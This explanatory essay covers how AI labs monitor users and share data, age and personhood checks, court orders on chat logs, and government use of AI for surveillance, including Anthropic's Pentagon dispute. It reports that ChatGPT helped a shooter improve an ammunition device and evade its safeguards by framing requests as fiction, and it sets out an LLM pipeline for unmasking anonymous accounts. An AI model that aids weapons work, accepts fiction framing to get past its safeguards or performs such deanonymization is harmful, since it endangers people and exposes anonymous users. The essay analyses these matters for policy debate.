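OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and employees had reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the time of the letter, and might now refer a user who hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of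 an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today.

O'Leary dated that change to several months before the letter, so OpenAI had apparently adopted the looser criteria before the shooting. If so, it doesn't seem to have applied them to users it had already banned. OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but the system missed this one. The company found her second account only after her name became public.

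David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it "looks like" OpenAI could have prevented the killings, and he supported a national threshold for reporting (Lethbridge Herald (2026)). Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon (2026)) reported that the province sued in September. Survivors and victims' families are suing too. OpenAI had information that the police lacked and decided alone what to do with it, though nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have stopped the attack the following February.

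The lawsuits also concern what ChatGPT told her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites reports in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her on how to improve an ammunition device and how to get around the chatbot's safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction. If those reports are right, a model that refused more reliably would have given some protection without anyone reading her messages.

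### Does reporting more mean watching more?

OpenAI could have referred the first account without watching anyone more closely, because its employees had already read the conversations. Catching the second account would have been harder. To recognize a banned person who uses a new name, a company has to compare details such as devices, payments or habits across accounts, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

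Employees would have to read even more chats to find people whom the software doesn't flag at all. Suppose that 1,000 of ChatGPT's billion users are planning an attack, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 900 planners and about a million innocent people, so employees would read the chats of roughly 1,100 innocent people for every planner they found. These numbers are invented, and a real system could do much better or worse. But as long as attackers are rare, making the software more sensitive usually adds far more false alarms than correct flags.

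OpenAI has published little that would let outsiders replace the invented numbers with real ones. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, about one for every five million users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or which countries they went to. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of those figures.

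Safety checks can lead to a user's arrest. On June 19, 2026, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported his messages to the FBI, which alerted Brazil. According to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), he had spent almost two months discussing what police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son. Officers believed he meant to do it by June 20. They found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances at his property.

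The farmer spent 54 days in custody. The authorities released him in August because the investigation had been slow, but they made him wear an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from the boy. By mid-September nobody had charged him. Under Brazilian law, a person who plans a crime has usually committed no offence until they begin to carry it out, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Rijo notes that the lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which would make it hard to tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI may have saved a child's life or caused an unhappy man to be held for almost two months over things he would never have done.

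Companies are mostly under pressure to report users. A company that fails to report someone who then commits a massacre faces lawsuits from a whole town and threats of regulation from ministers, while reporting a harmless person risks one complaint from somebody with little money and a damaged reputation. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) warned soon after the shooting that making companies liable for failing to report private conversations would effectively encourage them to watch their users more. Neilson made the same argument about a Canadian bill in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. He works for a civil liberties group that campaigns against such laws, but his reasoning about the incentives is sound, because vague duties with heavy penalties reward the companies that report most.

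In 2025 OpenAI had a strict threshold for contacting the police, and much of the pressure to loosen it came from elected politicians, which complicates the critics' case against the labs. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told reporters that it would help to know which conversations the police are "currently blind to" (paNOW). So far the evidence fits a company responding to blame, though a company trying to watch the public would also welcome such a request.

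Within three months, Canadian authorities criticized OpenAI both for telling the police too little and for taking too little care of personal information. The criticism about personal information came in May 2026, when four privacy regulators published the results of a joint investigation into ChatGPT's early models. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* says, among other findings, that OpenAI had not been accountable enough for the personal information it held. The Office also announced that OpenAI had since sharply limited the personal information it uses to train new models.

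Some proposals would ease the conflict. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, by the law professor Robert Diab, proposes that companies involve more police and mental health experts in designing their detection rules before any duty to report is imposed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* also cautions against starting with a duty to report. It would require companies to publish their plans for reducing risks and have an independent body enforce those plans. A regulator could then examine companies' rules for reading users' conversations without reading the conversations itself.

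### Guessing who is a child

A lab can monitor for violence without knowing who a user is, but to apply rules for children it must at least estimate the user's age. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 worldwide, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Software decides who gets this version by estimating each user's age from signals such as behaviour. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system has kept checking for new signals since October, so it can move someone into the teenage version at any time. Adults wrongly placed in that version can confirm their age through Persona, an identity verification company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both.

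A check on children therefore partly affects adults too. If the software mistook 1% of a billion users for minors, 10 million people would have to either accept a restricted product or show their face or ID to a company they may never have heard of. The restricted version still works, but an adult who writes in a way the software associates with teenagers can lose some access by staying anonymous.

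OpenAI says teenagers' safety and privacy sometimes conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* accepts that the conflict is partly real but questions whether one must always come at the other's expense. The design of parental alerts supports that view. Parents who link their accounts to a child's can't read the child's conversations, and when OpenAI's staff see signs of acute distress, the company tells parents only what they need to know. However, OpenAI's software and reviewers still have to examine the chats.

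### What researchers found in Persona's code

In February 2026, three researchers were looking for a way around the age checks on Discord, a chat app that was testing Persona's age-verification software. They found 2,456 files of Persona's code open to anyone on the internet. L0la L33tz reported in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the code could run 269 kinds of check. It could compare a selfie with photographs of people on watchlists and of politically prominent people, search for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage, and give each person a risk score. It could also keep names, faces, document numbers and device details for up to three years. One part let financial companies file reports of suspicious activity directly with US and Canadian agencies.

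Persona's software can run 269 checks, far more than anyone needs to tell whether a ChatGPT user is over 18. But Persona also sells identity checks to banks, which have to screen customers against sanctions lists and report suspected money laundering. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the checks are options and that a social network would not need the same ones as an employer investigating a job applicant. So the files show which checks the software can run, but not which ones it runs on a particular person.

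The researchers were most alarmed by a web address containing "openai-watchlistdb" and a parallel version of the software on a domain meant for government use. They inferred that OpenAI might be building a watchlist of all its users. The address does suggest that Persona compared some OpenAI customers with a list. This could be routine sanctions screening, since American companies are not allowed to do business with people under US sanctions and OpenAI sells worldwide. The researchers found no direct connection between OpenAI's version and the government one, and nothing they published shows that data about ChatGPT users reached a government through Persona.

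Persona replied that the files came from an isolated testing environment and exposed no personal data, a response Malwarebytes later added to *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Persona also said that no customer uses all 269 checks and that it works with no federal agency. Song told Gioino, however, that Persona was seeking FedRAMP authorization, which cloud companies need to serve federal agencies, so that it could verify employees. Both statements can be true, but the denial is less reassuring because Persona is preparing to take on government customers.

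Users find it especially hard to learn how long companies keep their data. The code allowed Persona to keep it for up to three years. Song said that Persona had deleted Discord users' data immediately after checking it, but Discord told some British users, on a page it later removed, that Persona would store it for up to seven days. Persona explained that its customers control deletion, so how long it keeps the data of someone confirming their age on ChatGPT depends on what OpenAI has told it to do. The user has to trust what both companies say about this.

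Theft of users' documents is a more immediate danger than a secret watchlist. In 2025, hackers stole the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users from a different contractor. The checks also may not protect many children. Malwarebytes notes that six weeks after Australia banned social media for under-16s, the country's regulator said platforms had closed about 4.7 million accounts, but interviews suggested that many children were still getting in through simple workarounds. The risk of having documents stolen therefore falls on the people who obey the rules.

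### How World ID works

Persona establishes a person's identity or age, while World ID is supposed to establish only that the person is human and has not signed up before. A chrome sphere called an Orb photographs the person's irises and checks that they belong to a living human. Software then measures the texture of each iris at many points and records the results as a string of ones and zeros called an iris code.

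The system compares the new code with every code already enrolled and counts the share of digits that differ. Two pictures of the same eye never produce identical codes, because light and angle change, but the codes differ in relatively few digits. The codes of two different eyes differ in nearly half their digits, as two long series of coin tosses would. If no enrolled code is close enough to the new one, the system treats the person as new and issues a World ID.

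This gets harder as membership grows, because each newcomer must be compared with every existing member. Suppose two strangers' codes match by accident once in a billion comparisons. The system would wrongly reject about 1.7% of newcomers as duplicates when it had 17 million members, and about 63% when it had a billion. Worldcoin, as the project was then called, hoped to enrol billions of people. In 2023 the technology critic Molly White questioned whether its method would work for so many in *Worldcoin*, published in Citation Needed. She noted that earlier versions had let some people register twice and turned away others who had never registered.

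A website that accepts World ID doesn't need the iris code. When someone enrols, their phone creates a secret number, *s*, and applies a hash function, *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The result, *H(s)*, goes on a public list of verified humans. To sign in to a website whose identifier is *a*, the phone sends *n = H(s, a)* and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the website check that the sender has a secret that produces *n* and whose hash is on the list, without revealing the secret or which hash is the sender's.

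The website can verify that the visitor is on the list but can't tell which person they are. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same *n* and the website can refuse. On another website *a* is different, so *n* is different too, and the two companies can't tell from these codes that they share a customer. This is much more private than sending each company a passport.

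Anyone who steals *s* can still calculate the code for every website and work out what the owner of *s* has done there, and a website that also asks for a name can attach the name to the code. Worldcoin conceded that "privacy cannot be enforced outside of the Protocol." A proof of personhood also does not show who is using an account. By 2023 people in Cambodia and Nigeria were selling their IDs, many to buyers in China, where the app was not available. World has since added a face check on the phone, which makes a sold ID harder to use.

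### Who keeps the iris codes

The zero-knowledge proof protects people when they use a World ID, but not when they enrol. Worldcoin said it stored only iris codes, unless users agreed to let it keep the pictures. White objected that a code unique to one person is itself sensitive, and that people can't replace an iris the way they can a stolen password. She also cited Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who worried that the codes might reveal someone's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions.

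World changed the design in 2024. The Orb now sends the pictures to the user's phone and deletes its own copy, and separate organizations hold the iris codes in pieces. In a simple version with two holders, a computer picks 0 or 1 at random for each digit of the code and gives the result to the first holder. The second holder gets the same result if the code's digit is 0 and the opposite if it is 1. Each holder has a string of random digits that is useless alone, but together they can calculate how far a new code is from the old one without reassembling either code. The protection fails if the holders conspire, or if a court orders all of them to hand over their pieces.

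*Sam Altman's World* (McNeill and Tucker, 2025) listed ten countries and territories that had investigated, suspended or banned the World project. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning faces and irises, finding that it had no need to collect the images or to keep them for up to ten years. In December 2024, the Bavarian regulator, which supervises World in the European Union, required it to offer a proper way to delete data, and World appealed. Brazil barred it from paying people for scans in January 2025, saying that money could distort their consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the data it had collected there.

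These four rulings concerned consent, necessity and storage, and none relied on evidence that World had tracked what people did with their IDs. But if the holders erase someone's code under the right to deletion, that person can enrol again, and World can no longer promise that each ID belongs to a different human.

By late 2025, about 17 million people had enrolled, by World's own count, up from about two million in mid-2023. That is around 0.2% of the world's population, so requiring a World ID from every user would be impractical for most websites. If many did require one, World's power would come more from excluding people than from watching them, since someone whose iris the Orb couldn't read, or whose ID the company refused to restore, might be unable to open an account. McNeill and Tucker add that the 2025 terms let World change its policies without notice, and pass its data to a new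 owner where the law allowed.

Altman also chairs Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World ID, but OpenAI does not own the company. His role in both companies leaves the conflict of interest that Elizabeth Renieris saw in 2023. However, OpenAI sends adults who need to prove their age to Persona, which competes with World for some of the same business. If OpenAI and Tools for Humanity had a common plan, the obvious way to make World ID unavoidable would be to require it of ChatGPT's billion users.

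### When courts and governments ask

Courts and others with legal power can override a company's promises about who will see users' data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to erase. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order covered most personal accounts but not the enterprise service that large companies buy. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but the court rejected the objection.

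OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November the judge ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users had no part in the dispute. Removing names helps protect them, but people often tell a chatbot about their jobs, illnesses and families, and a stranger could sometimes identify them from that.

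On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in California hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, ordered the public release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, except for passages such as those about making weapons. OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep the conversations sealed. The Canadian Press reports that Corley found the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Another court might decide differently if it hears better arguments. But if other courts agree with Corley, chatbot conversations could have weaker legal protection than email.

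There are good reasons to publish these particular conversations: the user is dead, the survivors want to know what the company knew, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping embarrassing material private. Records that let a company watch its users can also let the public find out what the company did. If OpenAI had deleted everything promptly, Corley would have had little to release, and the families would have found negligence much harder to prove.

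Governments are asking OpenAI for user data more often. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. In the first half of 2026, it received 146. Over the same period, requests for other information, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. These numbers are too small to suggest mass surveillance by the police on a service with a billion users, but total requests more than doubled in half a year, and each content request can expose months of someone's private thoughts.

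### Ways to learn less about users

Others can demand whatever data a company stores, so the most reliable protection is to store less or make the data less revealing. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool for studying how people use its models without showing analysts individual conversations. Claude notes general features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar conversations, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts and checks the remaining summaries for private information. An analyst might see that many people asked for help with tax forms, but not who they were.

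Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio recovered the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy. Since February 2025, Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude at work. In September 2025, OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT, in which software classified the messages and no researcher read them. These studies show that a lab can learn a lot about its users as a group without employees reading their chats.

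Clio is much less helpful against a would-be killer, because it discards anything too rare to describe a group. Anthropic did use it to find a network of accounts that were producing spam together, though none looked suspicious alone. To close those accounts, someone had to trace the pattern back to individual users. The original conversations still exist, so users' anonymity to an analyst depends on the company's rules about who may look further.

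Deleting prompts protects users from thieves and courts, but companies have reasons not to do it. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to let it train models on their chats, and it now keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years instead of 30 days. That change was more about improving the product than catching criminals. Labs would therefore have a commercial motive to keep user data even without safety checks, so the checks can't be blamed for all the data that labs keep.

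The strongest protection is to process information on the user's device. Discord promised that its age checks could work this way, with video selfies that never leave the phone. A website would then need to learn only that the user is old enough. Discord's promise was harder to trust because it was also trying out Persona, which received some users' data, but the method is sound. Companies could use it for most age checks if they accepted the mistakes and cheating that come with it.

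Someone can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, so that no company receives the conversation. This is the most private way to use AI, and it leaves nothing for a court to demand from a lab. It also removes every step from the automated flag to a police report. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used such a model, there would have been no ban in June 2025, and no employee would have had to decide whether to alert the police.

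## Do AI labs help governments watch their citizens?

A lab that checks its users learns about people who chose its product. Governments hold data about nearly everyone, but they have never had enough staff to read it. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two US civil liberties groups, cites news reports from more than a decade ago that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting nearly 200 million text messages a day. At five seconds a message, reading them all would have taken about 35,000 people working eight-hour days. If each message is 50 tokens, a language model that costs 10 cents per million tokens could read them all for about $1,000 a day.

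An agency with too few analysts to read everything it collects has to choose whom to watch, and most people aren't important enough to be chosen. People who handle the data can also object to what they see, as Edward Snowden did when he revealed much of the NSA's data collection in 2013. AI ends the shortage of analysts, and where it replaces them, it also removes people who might object.

### The price of watching every camera

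In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every surveillance camera in the United States. For one camera, the calculation runs as follows:

- One frame every ten seconds makes 3,153,600 frames a year.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame, that is about 3.15 billion tokens.
- At 10 cents per million tokens, reading them costs about $315.

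Patel counts 100 million cameras, so the total is $31.5 billion a year, which he rounds to $30 billion. He assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, so the bill would fall to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. By 2030, it might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House.

Patel gives no source for the tenfold fall, but Anthropic's prices allow a rough check. The input price of Mythos fell from $25 to $8 per million tokens in about eight months, which is a rate of about 5.5 times a year. The newer model is also better, so the price of April's level of ability has probably fallen further. But a scarce new model can carry a large premium at launch, while the price of one that already sells for 10 cents is much closer to the cost of chips and electricity and has less room to fall. Even if the price only halved each year, watching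 every camera in 2030 would cost about $2 billion, which the federal government could afford.

The estimate covers only the cost of the tokens that go into the model. If the model also wrote a 50-token note on each frame, at four times the price per token, the bill would rise by a fifth. Somebody would also have to connect the cameras, many of which belong to shops and homeowners, and transmit and store the pictures. Following one person from camera to camera is harder than describing a single frame, and the system would need enough chips to process 10 billion tokens a second.

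However, governments don't need to watch every camera. Simple motion detection could discard frames in which nothing has changed. An agency interested in protests could watch 3,000 cameras in city centres for less than $1 million a year at Patel's starting price.

That price is for an open-weight model, so an agency wouldn't need a lab's permission to use it. Open models lag behind the best ones, but that hardly matters here, because describing a camera feed doesn't require the best model. A lab that refuses this kind of work therefore shows its disapproval but does little to stop the surveillance.

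### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People often post their opinions under invented names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested how well AI can identify the people behind such accounts. Most of the experiments used people who had already identified themselves and hid that evidence from the AI, so the researchers could check its answers without unmasking strangers.

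One group was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person from what was left.

The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess about nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours. At that price, a government could try to identify 100,000 anonymous critics for at most $400,000.

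Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on 33 scientists who really were anonymous. Anthropic had interviewed them about their use of AI and published the transcripts with some details removed. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not be certain.

For larger numbers of people, the researchers built a four-step process. A model extracts revealing details from someone's posts, software searches a database for the most similar profiles, a stronger model compares the best candidates, and a last step scores each match so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the process found 45.1% of the right accounts at 99% precision. An older statistical method found 0.1%, and searching for similar profiles without the comparison step found 4.4%, so most of the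 improvement came from the model's reasoning.

People who write more are easier to find. In a test that matched Reddit users across film forums, with 90% of the proposed matches correct, 3.1% of people who had discussed one film in both places were correctly matched, compared with 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident, because somebody who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. But the study used GPT-5.2 and other models that labs have since improved on, so the method has probably become more effective.

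The four-step process ran on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic advised on the research. A lab can train its models to refuse an explicit request to unmask someone, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. A government could therefore use a lab's products to watch people even if the lab forbade it.

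### When false alarms matter

A government searching a whole population for a few dangerous people has the same problem with false alarms as OpenAI has when it searches for violent users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,300 of 330 million Americans are planning serious violence, and that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 3.3 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each person planning violence.

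AI makes it cheap to check everyone on the list again. At $4 a person, checking all 3.3 million would cost about $13 million. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, about 33,000 innocent people would remain on the list, or ten for each target. In practice, the two checks would make some of the same mistakes because they would rely on many of the same records.

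A system could also report a match only when its confidence was very high. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, their method could find 9% of those who did, with 90% of its reported matches correct. That would require no more than about one false match per million people without a matching account. Their test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low, and they call the conclusion a conjecture.

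A repressive state might not mind the false alarms, partly because it may be looking for a much larger group. In his January essay, Amodei worried that a government could use AI to list everyone who disagrees with it. If a tenth of the population disagreed, the same detector would correctly flag about 32.7 million people and wrongly flag about 3 million, or about 11 correct flags for each wrong one. People wrongly accused in such a state also have no court or newspaper to complain to. And if nobody knows what the system looks for, people may avoid saying anything that could get them flagged.

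Even a dictator faces limits on punishing people. If the state punishes loyal people almost as often as disloyal ones, loyalty no longer protects people. Arresting 36 million people would also take far more police and prisons than any country has. But cancelling their passports or bank accounts would take very few officials, so a government that can't jail all its critics could still make their lives miserable.

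### What agencies can buy

Whether an American agency may do any of this depends partly on how it gets the data. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches, doesn't cover some records held by businesses. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it limited that rule, holding that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's past locations from a phone company. Patel's claim that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a third party, such as a bank or an email provider, is therefore too broad.

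On June 29, 2026, three months after Patel's essay, the court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had obtained phone location data from Google to identify a bank robber. The court held that this was a search even though the data covered only two hours, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the 6–3 majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

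In both cases the government had made a company hand over the data. Agencies can also buy location data from brokers, who collect it from phone apps and resell it. Criminal Legal News notes that courts haven't ruled directly on whether the government needs a warrant to buy this data. The Stored Communications Act, at issue in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, doesn't cover brokers.

The ACLU and CDT describe how military agencies have used this gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) bought the locations of phones inside the United States, kept them in a separate database and let its staff search it with approval from other DIA officials. It argued that *Carpenter* was a narrow decision that didn't address purchases. Military customers also bought location data from a weather app and from popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The NSA and several other parts of the Pentagon bought records that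 can reveal which websites Americans visit. The FBI has told the Senate that it is again buying data that can track people, according to Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*.

The law is also unsettled for cameras in public places. Courts could still require a warrant to track people inside a church but not to track everyone who walks in and out, a distinction Tech Policy Press calls illogical.

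Officials can also stretch the laws that do apply. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The NSA reasoned that a small fraction of the records might become useful later. Few people outside the government knew of this interpretation until Snowden revealed it.

### AI that agencies already use

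US agencies were already using AI on such data before the current dispute. According to the ACLU and CDT, Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses AI to find leads, and Customs and Border Protection uses a predictive system to analyse drivers' travel patterns and choose vehicles for agents to stop and search. The State Department uses AI to search social media for people it suspects of sympathizing with terrorists. The FBI and two other agencies have bought access to a platform that can monitor every public post from a chosen area and estimate the writers' emotions. Police in the United States are known to have arrested at least 12 people because they trusted mistaken face recognition matches.

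The ACLU and CDT filed their brief to support Anthropic and chose examples that help its case, but most of the examples come from government documents or news reports. The brief doesn't identify an AI lab as the supplier in any of them. Police and immigration agencies have watched people using narrower tools from other companies, so there is little evidence so far that frontier labs are to blame.

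An agency might have phone location records without names, browsing records and public posts. A frontier model could read all three, work out which records belong to the same person and write a summary of that person's life. The terms labs set when they sell their models to governments are therefore important.

### Two red lines

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, which became known as its red lines. They ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", phrases that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.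 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from a later court opinion.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Hegseth publicly told his department to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a firm from defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage.

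The formal decision followed on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned the rest of the government from using them.

The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, had said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The clause could still matter even if both sides opposed such surveillance. Amodei argued that some AI-driven mass surveillance may be legal, only because the law has not caught up with the technology. He was right about bought data, or at least no court had ruled otherwise. An agency could buy location data on millions of Americans, have Claude analyse it and regard the operation as lawful.

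The Pentagon's actions were also hard to reconcile. It called Claude a risk to national security but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. According to Patel, it had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. A government would normally use such a law to secure something it needs, whereas it would label a product a security risk because it considers the product unsafe.

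### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In the San Francisco case, District Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports that it blocked both the label and Trump's ban while the case continued. Lin rejected as "Orwellian" the idea that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026).

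On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic again, this time permanently. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views and had denied it due process. National security, she wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it, which it would be unlikely to do with a company it suspected of sabotage. But MeriTalk notes that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

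The second case, about a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. That court was more deferential from the start, declining on April 8 to suspend the label. It thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges from interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the reasoning.

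On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two courts therefore disagree about the government's motive, and they also applied different laws.

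Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Lin blocked the broader measures, which would have stopped other agencies from using Claude and military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. These cases are encouraging for Anthropic, but three is a small number on which to base a prediction.

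### Whom the red line protects

Anthropic's red line on surveillance covers only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's people. It doesn't stop the US government from using Claude to analyse the messages of millions of Germans or Nigerians. Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but that reason seems to apply equally to people of any nationality.

A better argument for the distinction is that domestic surveillance can help a government stay in power, because it can find and punish the people who might vote it out, protest or report on it. Watching foreigners doesn't usually do that, and democracies have long accepted foreign intelligence as part of defending themselves. Someone worried mainly about concentrated power therefore has a reason to address domestic surveillance first. But foreign surveillance still invades the privacy of the people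 abroad whose messages are read.

The line doesn't fully protect Americans either. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government targets nearly 300,000 people and organizations abroad and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in touch with the targets. The ACLU and CDT cite reporting that Anthropic has not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the act. They say this raises questions about what the company means by mass surveillance, though they still support its position.

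### What "any lawful use" leaves to the other labs

Hegseth's January instruction covered AI contracts in general, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same demand if they want the Pentagon's business. A lab that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law and, in practice, often to government lawyers who interpret it in secret. A promise not to carry out illegal surveillance would add little, because the biggest gap in the law concerns data that agencies consider themselves free to buy. A contract that went further than the law would have to address purchased data, specify who decides whether the customer has broken the rule, and give the lab a way to detect violations.

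The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A lab can read an ordinary customer's requests, but an intelligence agency has good reasons to hide its requests from a private company. If the lab can't see them, it has to trust the agency or rely on the model to refuse.

On March 13, four days after Anthropic sued, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting it. But employees don't sign the contracts, and the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. Patel adds that even if the three leading labs all refused, the government could wait for a good enough open-weight model.

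### A veto in private hands

The case against Anthropic is stronger than the government's treatment of the company might suggest. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Patel, who sides with Anthropic, largely agrees. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, but keeping the right to cut it off during any war Congress had not authorized. No defence secretary could let operations depend on Musk's reading of the Constitution, even though the condition sounds reasonable. Patel says he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms too.

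Patel objects to what the government did after it turned them down. Hegseth tried to bar every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, when the government could have bought from a competitor. Anthropic could have lost customers and its suppliers of chips and computing power. Patel lists other ways a president could hurt an uncooperative lab, from withholding permits for power plants to enforcing antitrust law selectively, so he distrusts plans to regulate AI. The export controls of June had a different stated purpose, but they showed how quickly an administration can take a lab's product off the market.

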